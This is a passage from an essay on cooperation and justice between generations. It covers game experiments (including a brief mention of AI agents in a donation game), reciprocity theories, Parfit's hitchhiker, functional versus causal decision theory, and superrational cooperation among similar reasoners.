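This experiment provides much less evidence about cooperation between generations. The agents gave only to others that were playing at the same time. None of them made a sacrifice for a predecessor or a successor, and they gave up nothing by leaving their strategies behind. The three models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best systems. They differed so much from one another that there is little reason to assume newer ones would behave like any of them. The models' training data probably also included writing about games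 of this kind, so a generous strategy may partly reflect what people have written about cooperation.

### Where people depart from the theory

People seem to cooperate less in the game where they could, in theory, gain from it than in the games where they couldn't. Without advice, 16% of the students in Offerman and colleagues' experiment paid their predecessors, although a trigger strategy could have made this worthwhile. In the games of Hauser and colleagues and of Lohse and Waichman, 68% of people made a sacrifice for successors who could do nothing for them.

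The comparison is rough, because the experiments differed in many ways. The type of participant is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since Lohse and Waichman's participants were students too. How much the recipients stood to lose may matter more. A player in the pension game whose successor withholds still gets 15 or 30 guilders, but people who inherit an empty pool get nothing. In Chang and colleagues' game, where greed shrank the pool by only 30%, just 36% of students without a stake in the future showed restraint. People may be much more reluctant to leave their successors with nothing than to withhold money from their predecessors.

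The assumption that everyone is selfish therefore fails badly to predict giving forward, but the theory is more accurate about how people respond to one another. Students who had paid in the pension game were more likely to receive a payment, members of Duffy and Lafky's groups matched what others gave, and people in threes held back less than people alone. In each case, people acted on what they had seen others do or could expect them to do, much as the choice between equilibria depends on what players believe.

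The theory also correctly predicts that the horizon matters. Students in Duffy and Lafky's experiment gave less as they neared the end of their time in the game. Shahen and colleagues report an experiment by Sherstyuk and others in which people found it harder to limit lasting damage when successive generations made the decisions than when the same players stayed throughout.

*Cooperation Across Generations* (Pang, 2026) registers an experiment that would test the role of concern for successors more directly. Two players from rival families play a prisoner's dilemma once, and their successors then play it against each other. Each player's payoff includes their successor's earnings, multiplied by a weight α that the experimenter sets.

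In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 2, suppose the successors cooperate only if both their predecessors did. A player who defects against a cooperator saves 2 but leaves their own successor with 0 instead of 3. Cooperation is then better if 3α > 2, which means α must be above about 0.67. With Pang's payoffs, the threshold is 1, and the plan is to compare weights of 0.4, 1 and 1.6. *An Experimental Study of Intergenerational Altruism in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fan, Huang and Pang, 2026) uses a related design to separate the effect of talking to one's opponent from that of talking to one's successor.

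Neither registration includes results. If many people cooperate even at a weight of 0.4, they must care about something the payoffs leave out. If few cooperate at 1.6 unless they can talk, doubt about what others will do is the more likely obstacle, as it seems to have been in the pension game.

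## Whether benefits received create a debt to another generation

In Lohse and Waichman's experiment, most of the students who paid to fine selfish group members said they were thinking of fairness to later groups. They seem to have believed that later people were owed something, which is different from believing that cooperation is advantageous.

Whether a generation gains by helping later people is a separate question from whether it owes them that help. In Rangel's model, every generation can gain by spending 3 on a project worth only 1 to later people, but it is hard to believe that anyone owes this. In Gardiner's line of generations that never meet, limiting pollution is not in a generation's interest, yet many people would say that a generation that pollutes wrongs its successors. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, draws a similar distinction between theories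 of justice. Mutual-advantage theorists try to show that self-interested people gain by accepting fair rules, while theories of reciprocity hold that people should return what they have received, if they can.

### The non-reciprocity problem

Anyone who bases justice on exchange has to answer an argument that philosophers call the non-reciprocity problem:

1. People owe duties of justice only to those who can benefit them in return.
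2. Later people cannot benefit earlier people.
3. Earlier people therefore owe later people nothing as a matter of justice.

In 1714 the essayist Joseph Addison described an old college fellow who was tired of doing things for posterity and wanted to "see Posterity do something for us". If people owe nothing to those who have done nothing for them, they can still be kind to their descendants, but leaving them a poisoned river would be ungenerous at worst, not unjust.

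*Why we need future generations* (Corvino, 2022) sorts the replies to the argument that justice requires a return, and that earlier people therefore owe later people nothing in justice because later people cannot benefit them. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Utilitarians deny that justice requires a return, because they count everyone's welfare regardless of what each person can do for others. Defenders of indirect reciprocity say the return can go to a third party. Corvino himself holds that later people can benefit earlier ones.

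### Three accounts of the debt

Gosseries (2009), in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, works out what people might owe if benefits do create debts. With grandparents, parents and children as the three generations, his models are:

| Model | Who owes whom | Reason | Minimum amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Descending** | Parents owe children | The grandparents gave to the parents | What the parents received |
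| **Ascending** | Children owe parents | The parents gave to the grandparents | What the grandparents received |
| **Double** | Parents owe grandparents | The grandparents gave to the parents | What the parents received |

The ascending model fits pensions that today's workers pay to today's retirees. The double model is a form of direct reciprocity, since people repay those who raised them. Gosseries thinks only the descending model bears directly on the environment.

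He uses "reciprocity" in a narrow sense that Gosseries and Meyer explain in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*. Reciprocity in this sense requires that nobody end up having given more or less than they received.

### Gifts that nobody asked for

Brian Barry's famous objection to all such accounts is that receiving something doesn't by itself oblige anyone to give something back. If a neighbour paints your fence while you are away, you don't owe him payment, and a child has even less chance to refuse an upbringing than you had to refuse the paint.

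Gosseries replies that the real wrong is free-riding, which means taking advantage of other people's efforts without doing one's part. The usual examples involve goods that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as the light from a lighthouse. Gosseries extends the idea to goods that people can use up, so a generation that inherits a sound bridge and lets it rust is free-riding on the people who built it.

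This reply works better for things people built, such as bridges, than for natural goods such as rivers. Reglitz (2016), in *The Practice-Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, objects that reciprocity can't account for natural goods such as the atmosphere, which no generation made. Corvino points out that people built even bridges and railways mostly for their own use, and the structures simply outlasted them. To account for natural resources, some philosophers say that they belong to humanity as a whole. But then each generation should preserve a forest because later people partly own it, not because of what earlier generations did for the present one.

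It is also unclear why a debt to one person should be owed to someone else instead. Corvino imagines inviting you to lunch, expecting you to return the invitation, and then having to flee the city for good. You don't now owe a stranger lunch. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* (Fritsch, 2020) defends the idea of third-party debts, arguing that a generation takes responsibility for later people because it is indebted to earlier ones.

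Gosseries defends the direction of transfers in each model by asking what would happen if they went elsewhere. Suppose every generation receives 100 units from its parents and passes 100 to its children. If one generation returns 100 to its parents instead, those parents have received 200 and given 100, a net gain of 100. But the first generation gave 100 and received nothing, so even the intended direction leaves one generation with a net loss.

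A first generation would also have no debt to its successors, and Gosseries admits that the descending model can't explain why it shouldn't squander what it found. The same problem arises for later generations, because each, he notes, can count as the first for whatever it discovers or invents. The people who developed penicillin hadn't inherited it from anyone, so on this reasoning they could have let the knowledge be lost.

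If parents owe something to their children only because they owe it to the grandparents, the debt must survive the grandparents' deaths. But citizens disagree about whether the dead can have claims, and Gosseries doubts that a state that aims to stay neutral on such questions can base its environmental policy on one answer.

### How much to pass on

Gosseries compares the earth to an unstaffed mountain hut. A notice might ask visitors to leave the hut as clean as they found it, or as clean as they would have liked to find it. The descending model resembles the first request. Its obvious weakness is that if one party leaves the hut filthy, the next is allowed to do the same. In Corvino's application to the climate, a generation that inherits 100 units and passes on 60 does wrong, but its successors then owe only 60. Asking visitors to leave the hut as clean as they would have liked to find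 it avoids this decline, but the debt then no longer depends on what anyone received.

Changes in population make the amount owed harder still to determine. Suppose 100 people inherit 100 units and have 150 children. If they pass on 100 units, each child gets two thirds of what each parent had, but if they pass on 150, they give more than they received. Gosseries argues that none of his three models handles this adequately. The double model adjusts a little, because people who raise more children spend more on them and can claim more in return.

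Pensions have the same problem when each generation is smaller than the last. Suppose 80 workers pay 1.25 units each, so that 100 retired people get 1 unit each. If only 50 workers follow them and also pay 1.25 each, the 80 will get about 0.78 each. For the 80 to get back the 1.25 they each paid, the 50 would have to pay 2 each. In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups*, Bognár (2024) uses a simple model of indirect reciprocity to examine how such cooperation can break down in light of real demographic trends.

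Gentile (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, urges philosophers to distinguish age groups from birth cohorts. People who live long enough are young and then old, so payments from young to old can balance out over a lifetime. But people stay in the same birth cohort for life, and those who paid in 1.25 and drew out 0.78 never make up the difference.

### A chain of bargains

David Gauthier avoided the idea of debt. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he tried to show that morality consists of the limits that self-interested people would rationally accept on their own behaviour, so that meeting their obligations would also serve their own interests. He argued that these limits extend to the distant future because generations overlap. When people bargain with their elders, they must keep in mind that they will later need similar terms from younger people, who will in turn have to bargain with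 people younger still.

Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, uses a family to explain the idea. Your nephew, who isn't yet born, will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000. Your daughter knows this, so unless you set the money aside for him, she will save for her own old age instead of looking after you. If paid care would cost you more than £10,000, you are better off leaving him the money. He can in effect punish you for spending it, even if your lives never overlap.

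The philosopher Kevin Sauvé objected that if each generation saves only when earlier ones have saved, nobody will ever save. In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997), Heath defended Gauthier with a repeated prisoner's dilemma among overlapping generations. In Arrhenius's simplified version, people live for four periods, with one person of each age alive at any time. If x people cooperate, each of them gets 2x and each defector gets 2x + 3. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 3. Under a trigger strategy that lets the oldest person defect, the others get 6 a period and the oldest gets 9. Someone who follows this strategy for life therefore gets 27, while someone who defects from the start gets 16.

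Suppose that the four people in the first period are growing corn and can use a fertiliser that raises what cooperators get from 2x to 3x, but ruins the soil from the fifth period onwards. Cooperation will be pointless from then on, so by backward induction it collapses in the first period. The users of the fertiliser end up with 3 each, when they could have had 6 or 9. Heath concluded that every generation has a threat against all earlier ones, because its refusal to cooperate would undo their cooperation too. He said this gives people a selfish reason not to ruin the soil, which doesn't rest on any obligation to posterity.

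Arrhenius identified several ways the first users could avoid the threat. If the fertiliser makes the soil useless only in the fifth period, later people still do best by cooperating when they can. Someone born in the fourth period gets 22 units by continuing to cooperate and 14 by defecting, so the first users need not fear that later people will defect. By his figures, the four people alive at the start gain 10 units between them and the next four lose 18. The first users could also damage the soil permanently, as long as cooperating remained slightly better than not cooperating. They could even make life without cooperation much worse, which would give later people more reason to cooperate.

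Heath accepted that many such arrangements are possible and proposed that the generations choose among them through an imagined fair bargain. He also appealed to Gauthier's distinction between people who refuse only ruinous terms and people who refuse any unfair ones. Arrhenius answered that the argument then depends on fairness rather than self-interest. He seems to be right, because a selfish person would accept an unfair offer that was better than nothing, and Heath's later generations cannot expect a better offer from people who are already dead.

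Gardiner's *A Contract on Future Generations?* (2009) also finds fundamental difficulties in the chain. His test case is a generation that sets a time bomb to go off among people it will never meet. Each pair of neighbouring generations could get on well until the bomb exploded.

Heath has since argued more broadly, with pensions as his main example, that indirect reciprocity can create a single system of exchange among generations that never meet. If such a system counts as cooperation, theories about how to share the gains from cooperation also apply between generations. The argument doesn't require every gift to create a debt, but it leaves out people who aren't connected to us by such a system. Reglitz adds that indirect reciprocity may be unstable. He also thinks it bases duties on the wrong reasons, since people's claims should depend on their interests and not on their part in an exchange.

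### Justice that doesn't wait for a return

Gosseries suggests testing reciprocity on people alive now. Someone born with several severe disabilities may always need more from society than they can give back. Few people think that society owes this person care because of what they have contributed, or that their contribution determines how much care they are owed. If reciprocity fails in this case, future people's inability to repay us may have little bearing on what we owe them.

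In a 1978 essay, Barry similarly rejected Hume's view that mutual dealings are a condition of justice. He thought the powerlessness of future people counted against this view, since justice matters most to those who can't defend themselves.

John Rawls kept the idea of a contract but removed bargaining power by asking what principles people would choose if they didn't know their position in society or their generation. In Gardiner's pollution problem, people choosing one rule for every generation without knowing their own would have good reason to choose restraint, because every generation except the first gains from it. But anyone who cared only about the worst position would still vote against it, because the first generation loses.

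Besides such reasoning, Rawls at one stage assumed that the people making the choice cared about their descendants. The principle he reached requires each generation to save for later ones so that just institutions can last. Gosseries and Meyer report a disagreement over what kind of duty this is. David Heyd thinks the principle expresses the value of just institutions and a duty to preserve them, not a duty of justice to later people. Daniel Attas reads it as part of Rawls's theory of fair distribution, and holds that once a society can maintain just institutions it need not save any more.

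### What later people do for earlier ones

Corvino thinks philosophers have conceded too much by granting that later people can't benefit earlier ones. He argues that the living gain a great deal from the expectation that others will follow them. Firms spend on research because they hope to sell to customers who aren't yet born, and governments can borrow because future taxpayers will take over the debt.

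His best example is the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. It cost £9.5 billion, four fifths of it borrowed, and employed more than 15,000 workers between 1988 and 1994. The company that built it was founded in 1986 and paid its first dividend in 2009. Investors provided the money partly because they expected people not yet born to pay fares, so in a sense those people helped pay the workers' wages in advance.

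Corvino argues that, in return, the living owe later people "transgenerational sufficiency", meaning enough welfare to carry on the projects the living have begun. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had argued that many activities would lose their point if humanity were about to end. Corvino agrees in part but thinks the economic loss would matter more. He imagines a cancer researcher who alone knows that everybody has become infertile. She might keep working for the salary, the respect and the interest of the problems, but her funding would disappear once the news got out.

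The duty holds only as long as the living gain more from fulfilling it than they give up. Corvino believes that holding global warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C meets this condition, and cites an estimate that the extra half degree would leave average income 5% lower in 2100. But he doesn't compare the cost of preventing that loss with what the living would gain. He relies on uncertainty, arguing that if nobody knows which projects poorer descendants will drop, all long-term investments become riskier.

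In *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity*, Wiseman (2025) replies that Corvino hasn't found the relation that theories of justice as reciprocity require, whether they start from self-interest or from fairness. One reason to agree is that the living benefit from their own expectations. If everyone wrongly expected a large generation to follow, workers would still earn the same wages for digging the same tunnel. Later people also can't withhold the benefit, and Corvino accepts that they can't refuse whatever the living offer.

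### A generation that expects to be the last

Corvino tests his view by supposing astronomers announce that the sun will explode in 2100. By 2070, few people would lend money for long-term projects, and middle-aged people would have little reason to honour debts they had inherited. Investors in 2040 would foresee this and avoid bonds that might have no buyers thirty years later. The damage would therefore reach people who expected to die long before the explosion, which supports his claim that the living depend on others they will never meet.

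The case is less favourable to Corvino if the astronomers are confident but not certain. Suppose people think the end is very likely and stop investing for the long term, but there is a small chance that some of their descendants will survive. These possible survivors now contribute almost nothing to the economy of the living, so on Corvino's account the living could use up the soil and clean water without injustice to them. Barry's view gives a more plausible answer, because the survivors would need soil and water whatever their ancestors had expected.

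A generation that is certain to be the last can eat its seed corn without wronging any successors. This is awkward for the descending model, because that generation owes its ancestors, who saved the corn, as much as any other generation does. A defender could say that the debt lapses when nobody is left to receive what is owed. But the simpler explanation is that each generation should save the corn because its children will need it.

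The last generation may still have elderly parents. If its workers were selfish, they would pay their parents nothing, just like a known last player in the pension game. Under the ascending model, they should pay because their parents supported the grandparents, even though the workers will never draw a pension themselves. The double model fits better, since the workers received an upbringing and have no children to raise, so they can repay it by providing a pension for their parents. If that is right, the parents have a claim to support even though no one will ever repay it.

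## When it is rational to reward someone who can do nothing more for you

Fairness may require the last generation's workers to support their parents, but a selfish worker would see nothing to gain, because the parents can't repay the support and no younger players will respond to it. Philosophers usually use the case of a stranded traveller to discuss whether a self-interested person could still have a reason to pay.

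### The hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver there is a stranger, and he offers her a large reward if she takes him home. He has no money with him, so he would have to pay on arrival. He is also "transparent", meaning he can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he wouldn't pay. The stranger can see this, so he spends the night in the desert.

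Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do something they know they won't do, so a person who knows he won't keep a promise can't simply decide to keep it. He would have been better off as a trustworthy person, who keeps promises even at a loss.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with higher stakes. The traveller is dying, and being left behind would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town. She can't enforce payment once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

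Suppose the driver takes only travellers she expects to pay, and judges each one correctly with probability a. A traveller who would pay gets a lift with probability a and then hands over $1,000. One who would refuse gets a lift only if the driver misjudges them, which has probability 1 − a. If being left in the desert counts as $0 and the driver is 99% accurate, the payer can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and the refuser 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

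If b is what the help is worth and c is what the reward costs, it is better to be a payer when a × (b − c) is greater than (1 − a) × b, which works out to

a > b / (2b − c).

For the dying traveller the threshold is about 50.03%, so the driver needs to predict only slightly better than a coin toss. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a reference page on the case, also notes that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces would be enough. The required accuracy rises when the help is worth less relative to the reward. With the donation game's b = 5 and c = 2, the threshold is 62.5%, and if giving the reward takes as much from the recipient of the help as the help was worth to them, no degree of accuracy makes it better to be someone who gives the reward.

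A real driver may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let h be the chance that she helps someone who would pay, and l the chance that she helps someone who wouldn't. Being a payer is then better when

c / b < 1 − l / h.

A nervous driver might give a lift to 60% of the people who would pay afterwards and 20% of those who would refuse. Being someone who pays would then be worthwhile as long as the reward cost less than two thirds of what the lift was worth.

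### What to do in town

These sums compare kinds of traveller before the driver has decided. In town, the traveller is already safe and has to choose whether to hand over the money.

Causal decision theorists hold that people should choose the act that will cause the best results. Paying now can't cause the rescue, which has already happened, and would only make the traveller $1,000 poorer. They therefore advise the traveller not to pay.

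Evidential decision theorists hold that people should choose the act that would be the best news about their situation. They would cooperate with an exact copy of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, because their own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate. But a traveller who has reached town already knows the rescue happened. Paying would be evidence only of losing $1,000, so evidential decision theorists also refuse.

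A driver who foresees this will leave both of them in the desert. Either would have done better by signing a contract there that forced them to pay.

Functional decision theorists treat a choice as the output of a decision procedure, a fixed way of getting from beliefs and goals to an act. They ask which output would have the best results, taking into account everything that depends on the procedure. The driver's forecast depends on the traveller's procedure, because she worked out what the traveller would decide. The traveller pays once in town, because a procedure that leads to paying has an expected value of $989,010, compared with $10,000 for one that leads to refusing.

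This doesn't require the payment to affect the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the traveller and the driver to two calculators that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, it would be a mistake to imagine one giving a different answer while the other still showed 7,336. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) builds the same theory on it. A coincidental match, such as both calculators being pink, doesn't count, because painting one green would leave the other pink.

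Paying in town is an updateless choice, which means acting on the policy one would have picked before learning one's position. Before the driver decides, paying is clearly the better policy. The disagreement is about whether that still matters after she has decided.

### A useful disposition and an irrational act

Parfit thinks a selfish person can have good reason to become trustworthy but no good reason to pay. He calls this "rational irrationality" and illustrates it with a robber who threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber can only flee. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

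Gauthier, who tried to base morality on self-interest, disagreed. He recommended constrained maximisation, in which people pursue their own interests but keep mutually beneficial agreements with others who will do the same, even when breaking them would benefit them more. He thought people were "translucent" enough that others would often notice and exclude a person who planned to cheat. The crucial step, as MacIntosh summarises it in *Two Gauthiers?*, is that it is rational to acquire this disposition for its benefits and, once a person has it, rational to act on it.

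Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against this step with a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which lets him enslave the other. The victim escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and the bomber can see this. The bomber then briefly forgets it and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a useful disposition, the victim should refuse and die.

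Gauthier at first accepted this. He later said that people need to act on a disposition only while they have reason to believe that acquiring it made their lives go better. Parfit replied by supposing that ignoring threats had once saved the victim's life. The disposition has then done more good than harm, even if acting on it now will get the victim killed just as rescuers land on the beach. Gauthier could avoid this by saying that a disposition justifies an act only while it is still useful to have. But that rule would also permit the traveller to refuse to pay, because the trustworthiness that was useful in the desert is no longer useful in town.

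Gauthier eventually gave up the idea that rational people maximise their own benefit. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected papers, Hurley explains that Gauthier later thought people should follow strategies that together leave everyone better off than if each made the best reply to the other. A lift followed by payment is better for both traveller and driver than no lift, so the traveller should pay. Gauthier also came to treat having made a promise as a reason in itself. This is a plausible account of why people should keep their word, but Gauthier was no longer trying to show that a purely selfish traveller should.

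### The case for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the stronger claim that paying is rational even for someone who cares only about their own outcome. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to pay, it is also rational to act predictably as if you were bound, without having to find a contract. They add that using a good theory of rationality should be rational by that theory's own standards. By the standards of causal decision theory, however, it is rational to stop using the theory before meeting a driver like this one.

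Parfit had already rejected that last requirement. If the self-interest theory is true, a belief that contradicts it is false, however useful it may be. If the theory is false, its implications about what to believe are irrelevant. Either way, the advantage of believing that one should pay doesn't make the belief true. A correct theory of rationality might even imply that everybody should believe a different one.

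Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly by its results, since its followers get out of the desert and others mostly don't. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from 2026, objects that the theory's followers would do worse if a government tortured everyone who believed in it. But a government could do that to the followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how people behave in the problem, though they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely.

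The common feeling that the traveller should pay is weak evidence for functional decision theory, because most people feel differently about a parallel case. You are offered two transparent boxes, one of which contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. You can see that both boxes are full. Leaving the $1,000 is equivalent to paying the driver, yet most people would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such intuitions are unreliable, and suggest that the traveller's case may seem different because refusing to pay would betray someone who saved your life. If so, the feeling that the traveller should pay is partly a moral one.

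### When the outcome is certain

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that when people know exactly what each option will bring, they should take the one that is best for them. He tests functional decision theory against this principle with a choice between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated your choice and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, but you can see the bomb, so you know that if you take the left box, her prediction about you was wrong.

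According to MacAskill, functional decision theorists must take the left box and burn to death. In a reply to MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski defends this choice, arguing that it should be judged by the probabilities before anyone saw the boxes. Someone who would take the left box whatever they saw had a one in a trillion trillion chance of dying and otherwise saved $100. This policy is better for anyone who values their life at less than $100 trillion trillion.

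Another reader points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If there was no bomb in the simulation, the simulated person's choice of the left box needs no special explanation, and a real person who sees a bomb can take the right box without contradicting the forecast. The difficulty remains if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

The bomb makes updateless choice look much worse than the hitchhiker does, but Guaranteed Payoffs applies to both. The traveller in town knows for certain that paying will cost $1,000 and bring nothing, so anyone who accepts the principle must refuse to pay the driver. Anyone who thinks a selfish traveller should pay must reject the principle, and then needs another reason not to burn to death to save $100. One practical reason is that a person who saw the bomb would have good reason to doubt that the predictor was so reliable, but MacAskill's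 case rules out such doubts by assumption.

MacAskill prefers to judge acts and characters separately, each by its own effects, so he thinks it is right to be the sort of person who pays even though paying is the wrong act. This is close to Parfit's position, but MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because "rational" applies to the disposition and "irrational" to the act.

All sides therefore agree that it is better to arrive in the desert as someone who will pay. They disagree about what could lead a clear-headed person to pay once in town. On Parfit's or MacAskill's view, the traveller needs a conscience, a habit or a contract that will still be binding there. A functional decision theorist will pay just by repeating the reasoning that the driver foresaw.

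### Conditions for a rational reward

The argument for paying requires that the driver helped because she predicted payment, that her prediction reflected how the traveller actually reasoned, and that the payment cost less than the lift was worth. If any of these conditions is missing, a selfish person has no reason of this kind to give a reward. Those who side with Parfit can use the same conditions to judge when it is worth being someone who would give one.

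The requirement about reasoning is the hardest to apply. In a case adapted from MacAskill, the driver has heard that Scots usually pay, so she gives lifts to anyone with a Scottish accent. One Scot's decision doesn't affect her forecast, so a functional decision theorist from Glasgow would take the lift and not pay.

It is less clear whether a prediction based on past conduct depends on how a person reasons. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares predicting someone's decisions to judging them by their reputation, while MacAskill lists past behaviour among the things a predictor could use without modelling anyone's reasoning. A long record of paid debts partly reflects the reasoning a person still uses, so it seems a better basis than an accent. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for telling what depends on a decision procedure, and they call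 this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines are doing the same calculation. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one wouldn't, and omits it whenever an ordinary one would show it. The two machines do different calculations if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same calculation, written differently, if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is right.

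It also matters that the forecast led to help rather than a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to prevent a leak that would cost her victim $1,000,000, and who acts only if she expects to get the money. Someone who would pay always receives the demand and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse receives it only when she misjudges them. If that happens 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so a functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the demand. Paying is better only if the blackmailer misjudges more than one refuser in a thousand.

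### A gift, a kind stranger and a deathbed promise

If a neighbour paints your fence unasked while you are away, that alone doesn't put you in his debt. The conditions for a rational reward usually lead to the same answer, because most people who give unrequested presents haven't first worked out whether they will be paid. But those conditions can be met without a request or a promise. Suppose the painting is worth $300 to you and the neighbour hopes for $200. He knows you well, and would paint the fence for 90% of people who would pay him and 10% of those who wouldn't. Someone who would pay can expect to gain 0.9 × ($300 − $200) = $90, and someone who wouldn't can expect 0.1 × $300 = $30, so it is better to be someone who pays. If the painting were worth only $150 to you, paying $200 for it would leave you worse off, however accurately the neighbour judged your character.

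A driver who would rescue anyone dying in a desert gives the traveller no selfish reason to pay her. In the formula, h and l are equal, so the largest reward worth giving is zero. This is uncomfortable, because she seems to deserve a reward more than a driver who would help only if she was sure of being paid. The traveller may well owe her something out of gratitude or fairness, but can't justify the payment as the price of being rescued. Many benefactors fall between these two drivers. If a driver helps 90% of payers and 60% of refusers, it is worth being someone who gives as much as a third of what the help was worth.

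A promise to someone now dead can meet all the conditions. Suppose a mother will leave her son a house worth $300,000 only if she expects him to keep his promise to give $50,000 to a charity he dislikes. She knows how he thinks, and she predicts correctly nine times in ten whether he would keep his word. A son who would keep it can expect 0.9 × $250,000 = $225,000, and one who would break it can expect 0.1 × $300,000 = $30,000. After the funeral he is in the same position as the traveller in town. A functional decision theorist would pay the charity, and a causal decision theorist would keep the money. The argument depends on why she left him the house, so it holds whether or not the dead can benefit from anything.

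Whether he has a selfish reason to keep his promise depends on the details. If she could no longer change her will when he made the promise, and he made it only to comfort her, the house didn't depend on what she expected of him. If she would have believed any promise from any son, her forecast didn't depend on his reasoning. In both cases he has no selfish reason to keep his word, though he may still have a moral duty to.

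Raising a child rarely meets the conditions. Parents decide to have a child before the child has any reasoning to predict, and most would feed and clothe one they expected to be ungrateful. The last generation's workers would therefore have to support their parents mainly out of fairness or affection. Later help can meet the conditions, because parents who lend a grown daughter money for a house know her well and may do so only because they can tell she will look after them.

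## Cooperation in a chain of similar decision-makers

The driver in the desert helps because she has predicted what the traveller will decide. Two people's choices can also match without any prediction, because they reason in the same way. A line of players who each act once might cooperate this way, since nobody has to respond to anybody else.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose you play the donation game once against an exact copy of yourself, who sits in an identical room and reads the same instructions. Each of you can give up 2 so that the other gains 5. You can't affect the copy's choice, so refusing leaves you 2 better off whatever the copy does. But if your decision follows from your reasoning and not from chance, the copy will decide as you do, so you will both end with 3 if you give and 0 if you refuse. Evidential and functional decision theorists therefore say that you should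 give.

Correlated choice doesn't require perfect copies. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Oesterheld (2017) imagines near-copies who differ in one childhood memory or in how well they play basketball. These differences don't affect how they think about the game, so their choices are still correlated, and each can treat their own decision as strong evidence about the other's.

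Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that players need no similarity beyond being rational to make the same choice. If reasoning settles what to do, all rational players will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. The players should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, and will see that they should cooperate. Hofstadter called people who reason this way superrational. He denied that this involves any strange influence between minds, since neither child in the example affects the other's answer.

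Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends in 1983. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all nineteen others. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated or $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. His friends were all clever, but they did not all reason alike, and even the cooperators disappointed him because the reasons they gave were not his. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

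### Helping someone other than your benefactor

In the game against a copy, the player you help is also the one who can help you. Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that these need not be the same person. He said in a later talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (Drescher, 2009), that your decision about helping one person may mirror a different person's decision about helping you. Oesterheld credits Drescher with the point and develops it through a series of games.

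In the donation circle, six players who think alike each choose between keeping $2 and giving $5 to the next player. They can't communicate, and no one can repay the player who gave to them. Each player gets $2 if they all keep the money and $5 if they all give. So a player should give if their giving is good evidence that the player before them gives too.

If the six played many rounds, they could also cooperate by tit-for-tat. But the response to your gift would have to pass through all five other players before it reached you. If each passed it on with 90% probability, it would reach you only 59% of the time, and less often in a larger circle. The size of the circle doesn't matter for correlated choice, which depends only on how closely you resemble the one player who can give to you.

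In the donation ladder, the players stand in a long list instead of a circle, and each again chooses between $2 for themselves and $5 for their successor. Nobody gives to the first player, and the last player's gift goes to nobody. Even if the game were repeated, giving could not affect what a player later receives, because players can only give to their successor. But as long as the players don't know their positions, each probably has a predecessor who faces the same decision and doesn't know their position either. Those who give can expect that their predecessor probably gave as well.

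Correlated choice doesn't require records, as an unspoken contract would, because your gift is equally good evidence of what your predecessor did whether or not anyone notices it. People could also benefit from an unspoken contract by only appearing to give. Under correlated choice, Oesterheld points out, pretending to help is useless because it suggests that the people who could have helped you were pretending too.

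He also applies the ladder to a single life. Someone who cares only about their present experiences gains nothing from looking after their future selves, who can't reward them. But someone who does look after their future selves probably had past selves who did the same, and is now enjoying the results.

### How similar the players must be

Write P(C|C) for the probability that your predecessor gives if you give, and P(C|D) for the probability that your predecessor gives if you don't. Giving then brings you an average of b × P(C|C), and keeping the money brings c + b × P(C|D). Giving is better when

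b > c / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

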